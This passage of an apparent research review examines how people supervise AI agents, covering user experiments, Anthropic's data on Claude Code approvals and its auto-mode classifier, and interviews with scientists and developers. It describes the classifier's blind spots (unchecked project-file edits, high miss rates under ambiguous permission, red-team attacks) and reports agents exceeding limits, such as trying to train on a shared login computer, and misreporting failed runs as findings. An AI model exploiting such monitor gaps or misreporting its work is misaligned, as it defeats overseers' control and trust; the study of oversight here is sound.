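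The mere presence of evidence reassured participants. Some accepted a wrong answer without opening all the screenshots, because they could see support for every criterion they could think of. Others checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

The green ticks may have made this worse. The researchers wrote the lists of requirements by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. This was realistic, since a real system would often have nothing better to go on, but it made some of the agent's mistakes more convincing. A program that compared each requirement with the recorded evidence, as Liu's certificate does, could withhold some of these ticks.

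The list of assumptions was more promising. In the second study, participants praised it and some used it to find errors, because it showed where the agent could have chosen differently. For the breakfast report, such a list might include that the agent measured average attendance and compared it with the year before. An official could then object to either choice without reading the searches. She would still depend on the agent to list the assumptions that matter, and two participants in the third study suspected that a short list was incomplete.

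No display solved the problem of completeness. Every participant in the third study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they were trusting the agent to have searched everything because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

### Checks that could not reveal the fault

People might do better if they could run their own tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. All of them knew at least basic Python, the language used in the tasks. Before handing in a program, participants had to run a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions.

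In two of the six tasks, the agent's program was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the checks fail and produced a comment pointing to the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect, a fault that the checks did not catch. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

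In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, so hardly any of this was due to inaction. But in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they investigated a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those investigations produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant looked at the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

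In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund reveals this fault, because the total should be zero, while a test with a cancelled charge is relevant but does not reveal it. To think of the refund test, the participant must first suspect that refunds could be a problem. Similarly, the school official could check every figure in the breakfast report and still learn nothing about the schools it left out.

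Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the program. When they resolved a defect, they spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% when they didn't. This fits with stopping to read and think, so counting clicks or messages would be a poor way to measure how well someone is supervising. Eye movements and physiological signals such as heart rate were not reliable measures either.

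Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Among the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally claimed to be thorough were not necessarily more thorough than others.

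More skilled programmers also resolved more silent defects. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. The ability to supervise seems to come from knowing the subject, which is a problem if people use agents mainly for work they could not do themselves.

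After three tasks, participants learned how their programs had actually performed, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks suited the task better and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. This is still one of the more hopeful results in these experiments, because an organisation could give its supervisors the same kind of feedback by telling them later which of the reports they approved were wrong.

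A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If larger studies confirm the pattern, supervisors of a reliable agent would be least alert most of the time, because they would rarely see it fail.

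### Predicting when people will step in

If people do not notice when they are needed, the software could try to tell them, for example by learning when users have intervened in the past.

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which an agent proposes each step on a website and the user can pause the agent, reject the step or take a different action. In case studies on five common websites, people and the agent together completed 95% of the tasks, more than the agent completed alone, and the people performed only 15.2% of the steps. A small amount of human work can apparently improve results considerably when each step is visible and its effect is immediate.

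The same group then collected CowCorpus, a set of 400 recorded sessions in which real users worked with a web agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these sessions to train language models to predict when a user would step in. The trained models were 61.4% to 63.4% more accurate than the untrained ones. Leading commercial models reasoned well but predicted the timing of interventions poorly. When the researchers added the trained models to a working agent, user satisfaction rose by 36.8%.

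Huq and colleagues distinguish four styles of supervision. Some users leave the agent alone, some intervene often, some share the work with it and some take over. An agent that recognised these styles could interrupt hands-off users less and offer the others more chances to contribute.

However, a model trained this way predicts when people do intervene, which may differ from when they should. If most users don't notice that a ticket price is an estimate, the recorded sessions will contain few interventions at that point, and the model will learn that one is unlikely. An agent that paused only at predicted interventions would continue past the errors that people most often overlook. Higher user satisfaction doesn't show that the agent pauses at the right points, since users would also be pleased with an agent that never interrupted them about problems they hadn't noticed.

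Such a model would be more useful for overseeing research if it were trained on moments when an intervention would have improved the result. Someone would have to identify those moments by checking finished runs against the right answer. That is practical for ticket prices, but an open research question may have no agreed answer.

### From short tasks to research

All the experiments that measured accuracy used tasks with a known answer or a known fault, because the researchers needed one to score the participants. Such tasks leave out much of what can go wrong in research. The participants who used InterDeepResearch had open-ended questions, but they only rated the system. None of these experiments gave people a long research run with an important omission and counted how many noticed it.

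Short tasks probably make supervision look easier than it would be in research. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. Redoing the task takes a few minutes for a question about prices, but a supervisor can't repeat 80 searches or a week of data analysis. Participants also knew their job was to judge whether answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Errors that are rarer and less expected should be harder to catch.

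However, scientists who supervise agents in their own field know far more about the subject than people recruited online know about a currency plan, and they have more reason to care. The results for advanced programmers suggest that such expertise helps, but even these programmers missed about four in ten silent defects, in programs much shorter than a typical research project.

Small samples limit what can be concluded about particular designs. Participants in the third display study missed 11 of 24 wrong answers in each condition. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 28 percentage points better to 28 points worse, so the redesign could be quite useful or quite harmful. The broader finding that people accept many wrong answers with confidence is easier to trust, because it appeared with different tasks, agents and participants.

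Imperfect supervision can still be useful. Suppose one in ten of an agent's answers is wrong, and a reviewer catches errors as often as the participants did (13 times in 24) while rejecting hardly any right answers. About 5% of the accepted answers would then be wrong, so the review would halve the error rate and take roughly four minutes per answer. But this assumes the reviewer stays as alert when nine answers in ten are right, and the results on silent defects give some reason to doubt that.

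Researchers could feasibly run an experiment closer to research. They could take a finished run like the breakfast study, remove the comparison with other schools, and ask education analysts whether the district should act on the conclusion. Some analysts would receive only the report, and others would also get the plan, the list of assumptions or the full trace. If 54% of analysts noticed the missing comparison with one version, the researchers would need about 90 analysts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 74% with another.

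## How agents are supervised in actual use

Participants in those experiments knew that someone was studying how they worked with an agent. People who use an agent for their own work decide how closely to watch it, and many choose an agent so that they don't have to watch. The most detailed data on what they do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions with the company's models. Its findings on approvals and interruptions concern Claude Code, an agent that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer.

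At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each such action unless the user changed the settings. With full auto-approval, it takes every action without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from a user's message until the agent stops, so it can include many actions.

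Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it runs and intervening "only when needed".

The agent also stops on its own to consult the user. Anthropic had a Claude model sort the reasons for both kinds of stop, and these were the five most common reasons for each:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of its stops | Why people interrupted it | Share of interruptions |
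|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
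| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches three times as often as it stopped to ask for approval. Offering choices is useful in research because it gives the user a say in the direction of the work. But an agent can only offer choices it recognises. The breakfast agent, for example, would have to notice two reasonable measures of attendance before it could ask the official which one she wanted.

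### Other explanations for the rise in interruptions

Users can interrupt an agent more often without monitoring it more closely. A user who approves each action can object by refusing, but a user who has turned on auto-approval has to interrupt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If a cautious user gets two prompts per turn, refuses each with 3% probability, and also interrupts 5% of turns, they would object in about 11% of turns. A user who auto-approves everything and interrupts 9% of turns would object less often, despite interrupting more.

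Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. If experienced users set longer tasks, they would interrupt more turns even without paying more attention per minute.

The new and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The auto-approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have changed the default settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product.

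Many interruptions are not corrections. If the shares in the table also apply to experienced users, these users interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic's figures show how often people interrupted, but not whether they did so when needed. A study of that would have to check whether people interrupt more often when a turn is going wrong than when it is going well, and whether the work then improves.

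People were less involved in harder tasks. In data from software that other developers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each step, and they may attract more experienced users. Most research would count as complex.

The data come from one company, and coding is the largest use. A programmer often finds out within seconds that a program has crashed, but the school official may never find out that her agent ignored the other schools. A typical coding turn lasts 45 seconds, much less than a 20-minute research run, so a Claude Code user gets many more natural chances to redirect the agent. A Claude model labeled the complexity of tasks and the level of human involvement. It could mislabel a task, and its labels would not capture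 a person's later review of the work in another program.

### When people stop reading the prompts

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used this mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Users also have a lot to supervise. Average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week, according to a separate report from Anthropic.

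Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic suspects that users have it because they approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in an earlier article. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since users would be right to approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

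Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People had refused only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall, so they were less effective where a second check would have been most useful. Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

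The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so a careful developer would probably do better on a real project. Data from real sessions point in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

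Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. A plan describes the direction of the work, and users do not have to review one every few seconds. But the rejection rate does not show whether users rejected the right plans, and participants in the experiment by He and colleagues were very poor at telling flawed plans from correct ones.

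### What an automated approver judges

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. Future figures on auto-approval will therefore be a weaker measure of users' trust in the agent, since many users will never have chosen auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles each action:

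1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching the text of local files, go ahead without a check.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. All other actions, including shell commands, web fetches and the launch of subagents, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them.

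The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again, this time with written reasoning. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the user starts getting permission prompts again.

Published error rates vary widely with the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier, then did so again after Anthropic had strengthened it. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test, from before the August changes, in which it was unclear what the user had authorised.

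| Test | What the rate measures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 5.7% |
| 128 scenarios with ambiguous permission | Dangerous actions allowed | 81% |
| Commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Dangerous actions allowed | 11% |
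| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | Dangerous actions allowed | 7% |

The first three rates come from the earlier article and the last two from August. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the test with ambiguous permission, some dangerous actions got through because they were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

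A needless block does little harm, because the agent usually tries another way. At the 0.4% rate, an agent that makes 80 calls has about a 27% chance of at least one such block. A missed danger can do much more harm. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11% that still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

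All these rates concern harmful actions, the only thing the classifier was built to judge. Its rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve a harmful action, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier made more mistakes when Anthropic left this material in.

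Anyone judging an inquiry would need the search results, but the classifier does not receive them. It therefore cannot check whether they support the agent's conclusion, or whether the agent found a job's identification number in a record or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation for the sake of security, but in research it would mean that the classifier could not distinguish sourced figures from invented ones.

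Suppose the breakfast agent ran in auto mode. It could read the attendance records without a check, because reading a file changes nothing. It could also edit its analysis script to drop the smallest schools, because the script is a project file. The classifier would check the command to run the script but would have no reason to block it. As with approval by a person, this process would not reveal the missing comparison with other schools. A separate filter scans web pages and files for planted instructions, but it would not flag the catering company's success story, which makes a one-sided claim but contains no instructions.

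The self-driving company Nuro already runs agents overnight in auto mode to try to raise evaluation scores, with finished changes ready for review in the morning. Auto mode may prevent an agent from deleting the test data, but not from choosing a version that scored well by luck. The reviewer has to catch that, which is possible only if the record shows how many versions the agent tried.

### What researchers changed during a ten-week run

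Usage data show how often people step in, but seeing what they change requires records of individual projects. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* covers ten weeks in which an agent carried out about 100 experiments on image-recognition networks, using around 2,400 hours of processor time. The agent chose every hypothesis, wrote the code and interpreted the results. The researchers list nine interventions, including the original brief and the decision to end the programme.

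The most important interventions came when the agent could not tell that an approach was no longer yielding much improvement. Nine of its first 13 experiments improved the network, one by 21 percentage points, but only six of the next 29 did, and by very little. The agent still kept proposing changes to settings. The researchers then gave it access to scientific literature, let it change the code more freely, and required it to cite a source for each idea or label the idea as its own extrapolation.

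After that, the share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the share that succeeded rose from 21% during the stall to 38%. The average gain per success stayed small, rising from 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points. The researchers made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

The researchers also had to tell the agent to retune its settings when it moved to a larger set of images. It had carried over settings that worked on the smaller set without rechecking them, and several were harmful. For example, blending pairs of training images had made the network less accurate on the smaller set but made it more accurate on the larger one.

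In the last phase, the agent found a small improvement and then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. In its notes, it called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", yet its next proposal was another variation. Fei and colleagues found the same gap between what agents recognise and what they do. The agent eventually tried something different, which also failed, and the researchers ended the programme. The agent's instructions were to return to the first step after each experiment, with no rule for stopping the programme as a whole.

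The list of nine interventions understates the human work. The researchers also spent one to two hours a day during active phases on what they call passive oversight, watching for breakdowns and getting the agent going again. If the active phases filled all ten weeks, that would be 70 to 140 hours. The appendix also describes repairs missing from the list, such as a script to block training on a shared login computer after the agent attempted it twice. An organisation that planned for only nine short interventions would set aside far too little staff time.

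### When people judge only the finished work

In two other research projects, agents worked with less human help. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in credit for computing and AI models, and six days to work. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

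The two agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, after quick tests on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both finished hours early with more than half of their credit for AI models unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Automated reviews had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A person checking their work at the end of the first day could have questioned the abandoned aims with five days left to pursue them.

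The researchers spent more than 100 hours analysing the logs of these two runs, and few supervisors could spend that long. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers also acknowledge that their well-known views on AI progress could have influenced the study.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own everyday work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, so checking it against the logs would not have exposed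 the error, and a reviewer had to ask why the runs had failed.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a harness asks such a model whether its own report is good enough, the model will probably approve it too often.

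Another Epoch test asked agents to discover a new way to train AI models. The agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement that human researchers had gained from a method the agents had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026) conclude in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate this kind of research but will claim that it can.

These tests cover few tasks, and Epoch's standard may be stricter than another employer's. Epoch's staff already check basic chart-making less closely. They removed a chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that work. They relaxed their supervision only after comparing the model's charts with their own standard. Such a comparison is harder to make for a research conclusion that nobody has established independently.

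### Where human judgement entered

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result needed far less supervision for its size. About 10,000 agents working for 88 hours could amount to 880,000 hours of work, or roughly a century. That is too much for anyone to read, but a program checked the finished proof, so nobody had to.

People made the most important judgement, what would count as a solution, long before the agents began work. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote an official statement of the criteria. It explicitly allows a proof that the equations break down under a smooth outside force, which is what the agents proved. Without that statement, mathematicians might have argued afterwards about whether the agents had answered an easier question.

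| Project | What people settled beforehand | What ended the work | How people judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | The question, limits on the design and a measure of success | The researchers' decision | By test accuracy and the agent's research log |
| Two AI papers | The question, budget and deadline | The agents, before the deadline | By expert review, then 100 hours with the logs |
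| Epoch's tasks | The task and the grading standard | The model, when it handed in its work | By grading it by hand |
| Navier–Stokes | An official statement of the problem | A complete proof | By computer check, after confirming what the theorem stated |

Only the network-design project has a published record of people changing the agent's direction partway through. Some of their most useful interventions came at moments an outsider could have recognised without following every experiment, such as a long series of failures or a move to a larger dataset. Software could detect both and alert a person. It would find no such signal in the breakfast study, because the agent's searches succeed and its first result looks good. The official would have to schedule a review in advance, for example for when the agent has collected its evidence but not yet written a conclusion, and ask then which schools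 the agent had left out.

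## Interviews and fieldwork with scientists and developers

Whether the school official would think to ask about the missing schools depends on what she knows about evaluating school programmes and how much time her job allows. Usage data show neither, because they record only what people did. Some researchers have therefore interviewed people who work with agents, or watched them at work.

### A laboratory that tests agents

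*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, gives the most detailed account of scientists at work. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists give agents such as Claude Code ordinary lab tasks to find out whether the agents can do them in a way that other scientists would accept.

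Passi and Singh argue that people who give an agent a task also let it judge how to do the task. In their view, effective oversight then has four components: knowing what the agent can do and where it fails, observing its work, controlling its behaviour, and intervening promptly when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three, since a person with a pause button still needs to know when to press it. Yet the developers of the agents they observed focused mostly on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

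People can oversee an agent by auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, or steering it before it starts. Passi and Singh illustrate each practice with an episode from the laboratory.

In the auditing episode, the researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the margin the test allowed. The team found only when they reviewed the steps that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

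To see why the method matters, suppose that the light changes the speeds of five flies by −4, 0, 2, 4 and 8 millimetres per second. The average change is 2, but the flies differ so much that the light may have no effect. An agent that copies the third fly's result five times also gets an average of 2, but the flies now appear to agree perfectly. If it had copied a different fly's result, the average could have been as low as −4 or as high as 8.

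This one case shows that a correct answer does not guarantee a sound method, but not how often agents take such shortcuts. Few users would check as closely as a team whose job is to test agents. Even simple tasks can produce a lot to read. In another example Passi and Singh cite, five agents working as a team exchanged 90 messages to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

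In the monitoring episode, the lead researcher had to recognise problems from a few signs. The agent's task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. The researcher first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in opposition, something had gone wrong. He could also see the labelling rule on a graph, where a leg counted as on the ground if it was moving slower than 20 millimetres per second.

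The plot could not reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that overlooks this difference can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. If a camera records 200 frames in a second and a leg takes ten steps in that second, the leg changes between stance and swing 20 times, so the shift mislabels 20 of the 200 frames, or 10%.

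Passi and Singh present this as real-time monitoring, but the team does not watch agents continuously. Their account is better evidence for a well-chosen check partway through an analysis than for live supervision. In the breakfast study, such a check might be a graph of monthly attendance at schools with and without free breakfasts. If the agent had never collected data on the schools without them, the graph would have only one line.

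The steering episode was a debate about how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt included the goal, the data and the form of the answer, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor asked, "What would we call cheating?", because a detailed prompt could give the agent the solution it was supposed to find. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run.

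Someone who just wants a sound result has no reason to worry about cheating, but still has to write the detailed prompt. An official who can tell the agent which schools to compare, and how, has already made the most important choice. Passi and Singh conclude that better prompting by users is not enough. They want developers to let users click on part of a report and see the steps behind it, and they want employers to decide in advance who can stop an agent or demand a rerun. They also want employers to treat a departure from the proper method as an incident, even if the agent caused no visible damage.

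### What scientists want to check

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from November 2026, describes interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 is a research institute that develops AI models and tools for science. It found five dimensions of trust:

- validation, or being able to check the work;
- privacy, especially for data about people;
- objectivity, including the ability to recognise bias;
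- accountability, meaning that someone stands behind the findings;
- transparency about how the agent reached its answer.

Several participants checked AI answers against the original publications, but this check cannot reveal sources that the agent left out. Participants worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a preferred hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent omitted, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it accessed.

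Ai2 proposes testing agents on these points but has not yet developed the tests. A test of literature reviews could check whether the agent overlooks contradictory evidence, and a test of data analysis could compare its methods with those established by people. Such tests would work better for the fly experiment, where the laboratory already had an agreed method, than for an open-ended question.

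The scientists differed on what to delegate to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. These are different tasks, so the two might agree about either one. Some participants welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness when the manuscript was someone else's.

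The biologist's reluctance may not be typical. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

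Larger samples support the finding that scientists care about checking. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists and found substantial demand for verification of AI output. In the ChatGPT data, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. That figure excludes checking done outside the chat, such as looking up the original paper, which Ai2's participants described doing. It also covers ordinary chatbot use, so it may not apply to long research runs.

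Being able to check an agent's work can itself make people willing to rely on it. Scientists in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of agents for analysing complex data, were willing to rely on an agent when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. Those conditions are sensible, but in the experiments on checking answers, the presence of evidence also reassured participants when the answer was wrong.

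### How developers divide the work

Software developers have more experience of supervising agents than most scientists. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. They found four forms of oversight:

- **Prior control** means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
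- **Co-planning** means drafting a plan with the agent, dividing the task into small parts, or writing a piece of the solution as an example.
- **Real-time monitoring** means following the agent's actions and stopping it if necessary.
- **Review afterwards** means reading the code, testing it and asking for corrections.

Developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after a run, though this may not have taken most of their time. They rarely monitored an agent live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers mostly delegated small tasks, which took from a few dozen seconds to a minute. Those who spotted a problem during a run often found it hard to correct. One said redirecting the agent did not get it back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

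Using an agent also made the review itself harder. One developer spent quite a bit of time working out how to change something as small as a font size, because she had not written the code. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, in case the agent had changed something else. To cope, they used four shortcuts, each of which has an equivalent in research:

| Shortcut | What developers did | How it could fail in the breakfast study |
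|---|---|---|
| The plan represents the work | Checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it | The plan includes other schools, but the agent never finds their data |
| Passing tests prove that the code is correct | Read test results instead of code | The script runs and the averages are right, but for too few schools |
| A quick look will reveal problems | Skimmed the output and the agent's explanations | The report reads well, and nothing marks the omission |
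| The agent probably knows best on unfamiliar ground | Accepted methods they could not judge | The official accepts a statistical model she has never used |

When working in an unfamiliar area, one manager gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 6% of the time, but if they always make the same errors, it is wrong 20% of the time.

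Developers who took shortcuts were still careful with some of their work. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a similar pattern in decisions about permissions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Practitioners considered the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. They were more willing to allow limited, low-risk access than destructive actions or the use of sensitive data. Trust, time pressure and the importance of the task also affected how carefully they checked.

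Most of these considerations concern harm. Only the question of whether an action fits the task would help much with a search that is safe but pointless. Salerno and colleagues also suggest letting users distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach, which could be useful in research. An official who refused one caterer's web page could then tell the agent to stop relying on companies that sell school meals. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

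People may act differently under pressure than they describe in interviews. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Rules that participants had written in advance blocked fewer of these actions than having a person or a model review each action.

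### What a small sample can establish

Interviews with 17 people are good for discovering that a practice exists and why people adopt it, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. If 10% of developers had some habit, a random sample of 17 would have an 83% chance of including at least one person who had it. But if nine of the 17 had it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all developers with the habit would run from about 31% to 74%.

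None of the interview samples was random, so even these figures are too optimistic. Dhanorkar and colleagues began recruiting through professional contacts, and 12 of their 17 participants worked for the researchers' own company, a large technology firm where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. Ai2 used an existing network of US researchers and calls its study exploratory. Its participants discussed both tools they used and more autonomous systems they expected to see, and what they would check in future may differ from what they check now.

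What researchers ask also affects what they find. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what developers did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why their four forms of oversight follow that order. Salerno and colleagues kept interviewing until the last two conversations produced no new themes, which suggests they had covered most of what this group would say. But they based their survey on the interview findings, so it was less suited to finding practices the interviews had missed.

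People can also be wrong about their own work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools slowed experienced developers in early 2025, although the developers thought they had become more productive. A supervisor who believes she still checks carefully may be similarly mistaken.

### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that interviews and experiments like these point to a worsening problem in which "oversight degrades the overseer". Extended use of AI, they say, weakens the attention, critical judgement and subject knowledge that oversight requires.

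The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. The operator has to step in only when something unusual goes wrong, which is when practice and awareness matter most.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired supervisor may approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If that approval counts as success in training, later models will produce more such summaries, which are even harder to question. No one would have to intend this, but it remains a hypothesis.

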